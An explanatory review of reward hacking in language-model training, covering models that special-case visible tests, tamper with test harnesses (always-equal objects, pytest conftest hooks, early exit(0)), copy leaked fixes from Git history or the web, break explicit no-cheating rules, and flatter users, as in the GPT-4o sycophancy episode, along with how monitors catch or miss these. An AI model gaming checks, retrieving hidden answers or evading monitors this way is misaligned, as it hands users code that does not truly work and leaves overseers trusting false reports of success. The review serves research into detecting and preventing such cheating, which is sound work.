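| 6.6 | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 10 | 92% | 84% | 2% |

On easier tasks with a = 0.85, the same change takes ln(99)/0.05, or about 92 units. It is also much harder to notice, because by the time half of the attempts involve cheating, the pass rate has risen only from 85% to 87.5%, while the share of attempts that solve the task has fallen from 84% to 42.5%. If a is greater than b, cheating dies out.

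This helps explain why a reassuring audit can mislead. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed training with unreliable checkers and found that accuracy rises whenever J, the difference in pass rates from the previous section, is above zero. But J compares right programs with wrong ones, and a model can't choose to write a right program. It can choose between an honest attempt and a cheat, and on a hard task the honest attempt usually fails. So even when J is well above zero, a reliable cheat earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any task where the honest attempt passes less often.

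The two-strategy model leaves out a lot. Under GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, the growth rate isn't constant. In Rad and colleagues' equation for GRPO, the rate is also multiplied by x(1 − x) and divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the log-odds of cheating grow about 20 times as fast when cheating's share, x, is one half as when it is 1%, so cheating can stay rare for a long time and then take over quickly.

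Exploration is missing too. If x₀ is zero, x stays at zero however large b is, because training can only reinforce attempts the model makes. A very small x₀ has nearly the same effect in a short run.

Penalties can be added easily. Suppose a monitor flags a share d of the cheating attempts and a share e of the honest ones, and each flag costs c. The growth rate becomes

$$(b-a)-c\,(d-e)$$

With a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and c = 1, a monitor that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of attempt lowers the rate to −0.1, just enough to reverse the growth. A monitor that is right 70% of the time leaves the rate at +0.3.

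The model also holds a and b fixed, although practice improves both skills, and it treats all tasks alike. A real network uses the same parameters for every task, so a cheat that earns reward on hard tasks may spread to easy ones where an honest solution would have passed.

### Training runs that differ only in the checker

The clearest evidence that a gap in the checker can cause cheating comes from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks describe trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One verifier runs the rule and checks only that it gives the listed trains the right labels. A model can pass this check by naming the eastbound trains one by one, much like the median function that looked up its answers in a table. A stricter verifier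 first gives all the trains and cars new names, so a real rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the open model Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one against each verifier. In the run with the weaker verifier, they also tracked the score under the stricter one. The two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the weaker verifier's score kept climbing while the stricter one's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. With only one run per verifier, the exact timing means little, but the difference between the runs is large. The model's ability to find real rules stopped improving but didn't collapse, so this might not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although most people would call it that.

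*Steering RL Training* made a similar comparison using medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site. The model is told that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution. In the version with a loophole, the model can replace that function by defining its own `run_tests()`, but it isn't told this. An attempt counts as reward hacking if it passes the model's version but fails the real tests.

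Before training, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of attempts. In every run with the loophole, it learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it cheated in about 79% of attempts at test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The model trained without the loophole cheated in about 0% of attempts. The researchers varied the function name in the final test to check that the model hadn't just memorised one name.

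The two-strategy model doesn't account for those 14%. A correct solution gains nothing from a fake test function, but the trained model had learned to write one nearly every time. Towards the end of some runs, plain cheating increasingly replaced even these correct solutions.

### Where the first cheats come from

A loophole has no effect until a model tries it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model can also edit the problem or the test. Six of them got better at arithmetic and didn't learn to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat.

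Khalifa and colleagues then trained the resistant models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All the solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% were cheats. After this stage, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, though, several started exploiting the test within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended with cheating rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero.

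Developers often train new models on the successful outputs of older ones. If they select these outputs by test results alone, they keep the cheats along with the real solutions. In the experiment, removing the cheats first kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating near zero through the same reinforcement learning, and its true success rate reached about 78%. The examples also affected how the models cheated. With the cheats left in, Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, changed the target number to match an expression it could compute.

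The first cheats can also come from general knowledge about testing software. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard contest problems. They based the reward on a leaky evaluator built on pytest, a common Python test runner. Because pytest loads files that the model wrote, a submission can interfere with the report, for example by ending the run early with the exit code for success. They also used a strict evaluator, only for auditing, that calls the solution directly in a separate process and compares its outputs with the expected ones. They counted an attempt as a confirmed hack if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one.

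In one set of runs, the instructions described the tricks. In the other, the models had earlier trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment, and the instructions didn't mention cheating. After 500 steps of GRPO, all four models had learned to cheat in both settings. When the instructions described the tricks, the pass rate rose under the leaky evaluator but stayed near zero under the strict one. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. In the synthetic-document setting, the two Qwen models had some success under the strict evaluator, but mainly by special-casing the test inputs, so that evaluator had a gap as well. Hu and colleagues deliberately supplied knowledge of the tricks in both settings, so their results show how training affects models that have this knowledge but don't measure how often a model would think of the tricks unaided.

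EleutherAI, a research group, had much less success in getting models to learn to cheat. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and hints from which a model could work out each exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions asked them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were honest solutions with bugs that weak tests had missed. EleutherAI suspects that these models don't readily carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. That is hard to reconcile with *Steering RL Training*, where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model cheated in every run, unless the variety of exploits made the difference. Reinforcement is divided among the 26 kinds of exploit, so each gets less than a single trick that works on every problem would.

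### When honest work stops paying

The two-strategy model predicts that cheating spreads faster when honest work rarely passes. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tested a similar prediction. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and gave them permission to rewrite the test function, but did not suggest that they do so.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but their new tests contained real assertions, which their own solutions then failed. By about step 10 they had turned to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the assertions with print statements that can't fail. In terms of the equation, b was low at first because the models were poor at cheating, and rose sharply once they found a method that worked. The pattern appeared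 with all five random seeds for both models. In the final evaluation, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time when it could, and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%.

Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could earn from honest solutions. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, did return to it. In a second series, they limited how many correct solutions per step could influence the update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to cheating. The second series is stronger evidence because it changes the reward for honest work without changing the problems.

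### Gaps that training widens and gaps that it leaves alone

In all of these experiments the model could learn a general trick. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found in a preregistered experiment that ordinary false passes are different. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, as the reward, and five used roughly a hundred extra tests per task instead. Each run lasted 400 steps.

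When models were trained on the original tests, about 15% of the attempts that passed those tests failed the extra ones, and this share stayed flat during training. After training, models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks than models trained on the original tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had no measurable effect on skill.

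Zhang confirmed that 47.57% of the "false passes" were wrong programs, while some of the others were correct programs that the extra tests had wrongly rejected. The untrained models had already made most of the same mistakes. In the largest group of wrong answers to a single task, all 55 programs were different. They read as honest attempts and shared no method that training could reinforce. A wrong attempt that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so the update does not favour it. Zhang limits the claim to small models and short runs.

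A model can learn to cheat even when cheating and correct answers earn the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong digits before them. The model started from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

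Correct answers and copied hints both always passed, so the simple equation, with a = b, predicts no shift between them. Moya and colleagues derive the missing part. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which the network's parameters would have to move to make accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. The accepted errors gain on the correct answers when

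$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The product is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. The squared term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common can reinforce themselves. Copying a hint works the same way on every prompt, while a correct answer requires working through the rules each time. That probably explains why copying became dominant here while Zhang's assorted bugs did not spread.

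### Penalties, filters and audits

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can determine from the training record alone whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. The record contains the prompts, the answers, the verifier's rewards and everything computed from them, and it would be identical in either case, so a monitor needs outside information about correctness. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all the accepted answers.

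*Steering RL Training* compared several remedies. With a perfect monitor, a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer kept cheating at about 0%. Discarding flagged attempts let cheating rise to 0.9%, apparently because correct solutions that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data and sustained the habit. When the researchers made the monitor wrong 10% of the time, cheating under the penalty averaged 15%, and one of three runs learned the hack. This roughly fits the equation for penalties, which leaves such a monitor only a narrow margin.

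A monitor that read the model's internal activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet the penalty based on it still kept cheating at 0%. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a monitor misses cheats or wrongly flags honest attempts. The researchers suggest this monitor may also have picked up early signs of cheating.

Less cheating doesn't always mean more real solutions. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues got cheating below 20% by telling the model not to modify the tests, but with the stricter wording its true success rate fell to zero. Penalties reduced cheating more slowly, but the model kept improving. Cheating was easy for their monitor to detect because every cheat in that game requires editing a file. A simple comparison of the files reveals such edits, but it wouldn't reveal special-casing.

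### The racing boat and the repair program

Reward hacking is much older than language models. Skalse and colleagues open with an example that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described at OpenAI in 2016, in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles through them. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% higher than human players.

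GenProg, a program-repair system from 2009, is a closer precedent for code. It made random edits to a faulty program, kept the versions that passed more tests and repeated the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes two experiments in which it exploited the tests. In one, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, but the tests checked only that the output was in order, so it produced a program that always returned an empty list. In the other, the tests compared each program's output with the expected output in a file. One version deleted the file, and the comparison then gave it a perfect score.

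Both of GenProg's tricks recur in current training. The empty list satisfies an incomplete specification, as a list of train names does. Deleting the file is tampering, like replacing `run_tests()`. The sudden change also appears in several older experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, where the proxy and the true reward rose together before the true reward collapsed.

The boat example applies less well to code. The game's score had no natural limit, so the boat could score more by circling in the lagoon than by winning the race. A program that cheats to pass every test can't score higher than a correct one, so making honest work succeed more often removes much of the incentive to cheat. The game also rewarded a stand-in for progress, while a unit test checks at least part of the result the user wants. Partial credit for code, such as a bonus for compiling, brings back some of the boat's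 problem.

Language models also start with far more knowledge than GenProg, which had no description of what sorting was for and found the empty list by trial and error. A language model has usually read about both sorting and test runners, so it may already have some chance of producing a cheat before training begins.

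## The ways code models cheat

A passing test run shows that a harness reported the expected results for certain inputs. It doesn't show how the program behaves on other inputs, whether the harness really ran the tests, or where the program came from. A model can therefore cheat by special-casing the tested inputs, tampering with the harness, or retrieving an existing answer instead of writing its own.

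### Special-casing

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark that shows coding agents one set of tests and hides another, includes an extreme example of special-casing. One agent's program relied on a lookup table, like the median function that looked up its answers by the length of the list, and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The hidden tests add no requirements and only check that the features in the specification work together.

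Another program in *SpecBench* passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, apparently because it handled features separately and failed when a test combined them. The researchers who inspected it did not think this was deliberate.

Reading the code gives better evidence of special-casing than a gap between the two scores. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, extracts the numbers and strings from a model's change and looks for the same values in the tests. A reviewer then discards harmless matches, such as 0 or a standard error message, and examines the rest. This check would catch the lookup table for median, because the values 2, 6 and 5.5 are all expected results in the tests. The procedure also changes a suspicious input slightly. If it adds 10 to each of the nine numbers in the test list, the median should rise from 6 to 16, but the lookup table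 still returns 6.

Special-casing can be subtler than a table of expected outputs. Suppose a test checks that a function raises a `DecodingError` when its input is corrupt. A model can wrap the whole function in a handler that turns every exception into a `DecodingError`. The test passes, but the function now also reports a missing file or a bug in its own code as corrupt input.

Visible tests also serve as part of the specification, so it isn't always wrong to write code with them in mind. *The Verification Horizon* classifies a case from Carbon, a date library, as overfitting to visible tests. The agent noticed that the tests explicitly set the default conversion factors and that they expected calendar arithmetic, so it added a branch that checks whether a user has changed the factors. The branch might be a hack or a reasonable inference about what the maintainers want.

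More varied hidden tests are the natural remedy for special-casing, since a table of known answers is useless on inputs the model can't predict. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with a model judge and a check for edited test files as ways to detect cheating on programming problems. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little, probably because honest programs with bugs fail them too. That ambiguity is a problem when counting cheats but matters much less in training, where neither a lookup table nor a buggy program should earn a reward.

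Extra tests help only with the property they measure. Shetty and Jain (2025) ran a benchmark in which models speed up real software. A patch must keep the software correct and reach at least 95% of the speedup that a human expert achieved. They found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests didn't catch.

### Tampering

The reward usually depends on the test runner's exit code, so the training system has no direct evidence that any comparison took place. In a typical setup, the submitted program runs inside the process that is supposed to check it.

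A model can therefore tamper with the result without editing a test. One of the tricks that Hu and colleagues studied uses an object that claims to be equal to everything:

```
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(xs):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

When Python evaluates `median([7, 1, 5]) == 5`, it runs the comparison method of the object that `median` returns. A submission can return an object whose comparison method always returns True, so the test passes whatever the expected value is. A submission can also include a `conftest.py`, a settings file that pytest loads automatically, and use it to make pytest report every test as passed. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group at UC Berkeley used a similar pytest hook to build an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified.

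*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an agent that learned two such tricks during training. It called `exit(0)`, which ended the program with the code for success before all the unit tests had run, and it raised the exception that makes a test runner skip a test.

To stop tampering, developers have to isolate the harness, because better tests don't prevent it. A program that exits before the first assertion skips them all, and an always-equal object passes every equality check. One way to isolate the harness is to run the submission in a separate process that can return only plain data, such as text, and to compare that data with the expected output outside that process. The always-equal object then has no effect, because the returned data doesn't include its comparison method, and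 an early exit leaves the output missing. *Train What You Deploy* copies the tests in after the agent has finished, which protects the test files but not a process that loads both the tests and the submission.

### Answer retrieval

A retrieved program may be completely correct. If the model copies the project developers' fix, the code passes the visible tests, the hidden tests and any better tests that someone adds later. The checker has no record of how the model got the program.

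Tasks built from public projects are especially vulnerable to cheating because someone has already solved them. Projects usually keep their history in Git, which stores a snapshot of the code for each recorded change, called a commit. Restoring a project to its state before the fix moves a pointer to an older snapshot. The later snapshots, including the one with the fix, stay on disk until Git prunes them, and anyone who knows the right commands can read them.

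In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on four kinds of task together, including CodeWorld, where the agent adds whole features to existing software. Some of the training tasks contained such leaks. On a Django task, a model used the command `git show` to display the fix and then applied it. In CodeWorld, a model copied the missing code from `build/lib`, a directory left over from an earlier build of the same software. Other copies of the code turned up in package archives and caches.

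In one early run, this copying occurred in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84% of those that earned a reward. An attempt with copying was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one without. In the two-strategy model, this gap means that training strongly favoured cheating over honest work. The comparison isn't controlled, because copies may have been easier to find on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals so that an agent's edits couldn't affect its score.

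The same behaviour inflates the scores of finished models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks, without showing it which had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. Usually the agent had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. In one case it retrieved hidden test files and hardcoded the error message they expected, which combines retrieval with special-casing.

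Sometimes an agent can infer from its environment that a solution already exists. One task asked for a fix to a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

Jain then reran the benchmark with the old history removed and the network closed except for downloading packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its original passes, those passes made up about 55 percentage points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points. So Opus could probably have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. The estimate is rough, partly because the model may still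 have remembered some fixes from its training text.

Isolation can remove an answer from the disk and the network, but not from a model's memory, and many ordinary tasks require a network. Jain prefers tasks from private projects because they avoid both problems. The other remedy for cheating is to record each attempt and inspect how the model reached its solution.

### What passing attempts look like from the inside

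In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used an automated review to label behaviour in a Qwen model's attempts at training tasks. The team then compared the pass rate of the attempts showing each behaviour with the overall pass rate of 59.99%.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
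| Changing the test harness | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Patching with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Looking up the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |

Attempts that changed the harness did worst, and those that retrieved the solution did best. Tampering may still do harm in other settings. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and closed the network for tasks that didn't need it, and says that such hardening reduced the reward from several known leaks. Agents may also turn to tampering when a task is going badly, in which case the task's difficulty explains the low pass rate. All the correlations are weak, and the strongest is −0.113 on a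 scale from −1 to 1.

Some of the labelled behaviour also looks innocent. In one example labelled as harness tampering, from the web browser qutebrowser, the agent planned to add a marker to skip tests on versions of a library that lack the feature under test. Programmers do this routinely. In another, labelled as tampering with tests, the agent was told not to modify the tests and created a separate test file to reproduce a Django bug. The table therefore counts possible rather than confirmed cheating.

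Because retrieval still earned reward, the team added a monitor to the training. It checks each attempt's commands, network requests, Git operations, files and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and matches are penalized. Periodically, another agent reviews a sample of recent attempts, prioritizing those that passed and those that triggered the monitor. The team adds new shortcuts to the list if they keep recurring.

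The team compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it. The figures are averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered it ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

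The monitor used in training also determined which passes counted as clean, so a model that had learned to retrieve answers in a way the monitor doesn't recognise would show the same large fall, from 28.57% to 0.56%. The total pass rate is some evidence against this, because it fell by almost 8 points, as one would expect if the model had given up some answers it couldn't work out itself. If the model had merely learned to evade the monitor, the rate would probably have stayed near 69%. A test in a sealed environment, or a human audit of the clean passes, would be stronger evidence.

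The model trained without the monitor may have been able to solve many of the tasks on which it retrieved the answer, as Opus apparently could. If so, some of the 20-point gain in clean passes reflects a change in habit rather than skill.

Monitoring can also use the model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues found this effective for detecting cheating, but warned that penalising what the reasoning reveals can teach a model to cheat without writing about it.

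### When nobody has forbidden it

A developer fixing a bug in an old version of a library will often look for the fix in a newer one. A coding agent asked to do the same job is right to do this too, since ignoring an existing fix would waste time. If the task is an exercise and the instructions don't mention looking up the fix, it is harder to say whether doing so counts as reward hacking.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models under two sets of instructions. The standard set neither allowed nor forbade looking up a solution. With these instructions and network access, a panel of three model judges found attempted shortcuts in 60.7% to 90.1% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on the model. The range fell to 9.8% to 14.2% when the instructions required an original solution and ruled out other sources. The models therefore largely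 complied when the rule was explicit.

Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, found a similar pattern in computer security. They ran 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string, the flag. The checker only compares strings, so a flag copied from a published walkthrough earns the same credit as one obtained by breaking in. They audited every attempt with a model judge and a pattern-matching script, and humans reviewed the disputed cases.

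| Instructions | Passes | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about cheating | 210 | 78 (37.1%) |
| Solve it legitimately; no searching for the solution | 204 | 30 (14.7%) |
| Detailed list of forbidden actions; any of them means failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) |

When there was no rule, nearly all the cheating involved web searches. These figures slightly overstate how many flags came from retrieval, because the audit counted a pass as cheating if the agent tried a forbidden shortcut at any point, even one that didn't supply the flag. Calling it "cheating" when there was no rule is also debatable, since the researchers gave the agents a web search tool and didn't restrict its use.

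Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of attempted cheating, at 65.2% of challenges. It passed 19 challenges, but only 8 of them cleanly. With the moderate rule, it passed 20, all cleanly. Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, so small differences mean little, but the increase from 8 to 20 clean passes is large. Opus had evidently been searching for answers to challenges it could solve itself.

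Even under the strictest instructions, eight models had passes that involved cheating. Web searches fell from 161 cases to 25 between the first condition and the last, while attempts to read the flag from the agent's own sandbox rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases under the strictest rule, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it, which is reward hacking by any definition.

When retrieval isn't forbidden, whether to call it cheating depends on the purpose of the judgement. A benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can solve the problem, and a training task is meant to teach it how. Retrieval defeats both purposes, so it makes sense to count it as reward hacking when judging a score or a training run. It is much weaker evidence of misconduct by the model, which may have had no way to tell an exercise from a request for a working fix. Consistent with this, Kouremetis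 and colleagues cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that models, when asked about their cheating, acknowledged it as impermissible less than half the time.

Researchers also define cheating differently. Ludwig and colleagues count it as an exploit if a model acts on a fix it remembers from training. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts recall as legitimate because the model already has this knowledge when the task begins. Rates from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable. Gui's definition seems better, since a model can hardly avoid using what it has learned.

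### Searching for an answer that isn't there

Gui tested what models do when there is no solution to retrieve. The sandbox had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits from the project history. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 problems from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. The agents could read the code and propose a plan but not edit anything.

Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. Gui sorts the attempts by how far they go beyond ordinary engineering. Some agents looked for later commits on other branches or tried to download the fix. Some searched Git's raw storage for commits that no branch pointed to. Others left the project and searched the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests.

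DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did all of this on a task about a bug in Linux's networking code. It wrote in its reasoning that this was "a benchmark setup" and that the fix might still be in the repository. When all its searches had failed, it settled on its own plan. On a task from the video software FFmpeg, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that the project had fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code.

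The classification is sometimes harsh. Gui concedes that on one task about a broken build, inspecting the installed packages was probably ordinary engineering. The same could be true of some other disk searches, because programmers often look for header files and libraries. Searching Git's storage for unreachable commits is much harder to explain as ordinary engineering.

Gui argues that this behaviour is a "learned shortcut" that models acquired in training environments that leaked the answer, and not a sign of intelligence. The study has no data on how the models were trained, so the evidence must come from other work. The MACO-RL run shows that training environments do leak answers, and that training then rewards copying them. *The Verification Horizon* compares a run without a monitor to a run with penalties. Without the monitor, a growing share of the successful attempts relied on flagged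 shortcuts, while the run with penalties ended with almost none. Training can therefore establish or suppress the habit in at least one model.

Other explanations remain possible. Before any reinforcement learning, models are trained on a great deal of text about Git and fixing old software, and many engineers would look for an existing fix. Gui gave all the models the same tools and instructions, so those can't explain the differences between models, but differences in ability or training text could. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce cheating easily. EleutherAI found this with small Qwen models, although the exploits there were flaws in checkers, not leaked answers.

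Claude Opus 4.8's cheating evidently depends on the situation, including which tools work and what the instructions say, so it is the hardest case to explain as a fixed habit. In Gui's test, the model made almost no attempt to find the answer, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. But in Jain's audit, it retrieved 63% of its successful fixes, and in the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, it had the highest rate of cheating when the instructions didn't forbid it. Both of those tests provided a working web connection.

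Some evidence supports the claim that the behaviour isn't a sign of intelligence. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship between a model's ability to solve the challenges and its tendency to cheat. But Jain found that sealing the environment lowered the scores of newer Claude models more than those of older ones, which suggests that retrieval grows with ability, though the gaps were generally smaller for GPT models. To test the explanation properly, someone would have to train copies of one model in leaky and sealed environments and then see which copies search for answers that aren't there.

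## Reward hacking where the judge is a person or a model

Models can cheat checks that run code by using leaked fixes or rewriting test functions, but reward hacking also occurs where the reward comes from judgement. Researchers had measured it against learned reward models by 2022, before training on unit tests became a major stage of building language models, so running code can't be its only cause.

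### Past the peak

As training raises the score from a learned reward model, the answers eventually stop improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on this "gold" model's preferences, optimised answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

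To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write the answer than the old one. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

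The first formula is for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning. Roughly, α describes how much early optimisation helps and β how fast the benefit wears off. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1), where their derivatives are zero.

For best-of-n, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when the proxy picks the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 for the best of 1,000 and 0.38 for the best of a million, although the proxy score keeps rising. In the experiments, larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, which DeepSeek also used in training, had much the same effect as stopping early.

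The gold judge was a model, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's, and the numbers may not apply to human judges. Later work found the same problem elsewhere and only partial fixes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxies and scored answers pessimistically when the proxies' scores differed. This practically eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that the members of an ensemble often share errors, which a policy can still exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The decline often began before the first pass through the data had finished.

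Unlike a test suite's score, a reward model's score usually has no maximum. Making the model being trained better at honest work therefore doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because a wrong answer in a tone the reward model favors can still score higher than a correct one.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered its users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy.

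The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI made this diagnosis after the fact and didn't publish training runs that separate the effects of the changes. The diagnosis is still plausible, because Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already found that both people and preference models sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

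OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up button. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model.

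*The Verification Horizon* takes a more favourable view of user feedback. It calls users the most faithful verifiers, and relatively robust ones, because they judge by what is useful to them. Its feedback came from senior software engineers using a coding assistant at work. The Qwen Team had a language model label 535,737 rounds of these conversations. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the rounds contained negative feedback and only 3.5% positive, because engineers tend to complain when something breaks and otherwise move on to the next request. Both accounts of user feedback can be right about their own users, since an engineer who runs the assistant's code soon finds out whether it works, while someone who asks ChatGPT whether a business plan is brilliant may not find out until long after rating the answer, if ever.

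### What model judges can be made to like

Replacing people with a model judge makes judging cheaper but introduces the model's own quirks. Jia and colleagues report that creative-writing models trained against ordinary reward models tend to append long explanations of how perfectly the piece meets the request, even when it doesn't. They give no rate for this, but treat it and a bias towards length as known weaknesses of such rewards.

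Jia and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when comparing pairs of texts, gave the higher score to the first text in around 60% of cases, even though they had shown it every pair in both orders. Training can't easily exploit this bias if the model writing the text doesn't control the order. That model does control the length of its text and what the text claims about itself, so training can amplify the judge's biases about those. The researchers balanced the order and weighted the updates to reduce the order bias, and replaced the single score with a comparison of two answers to reduce the other biases.

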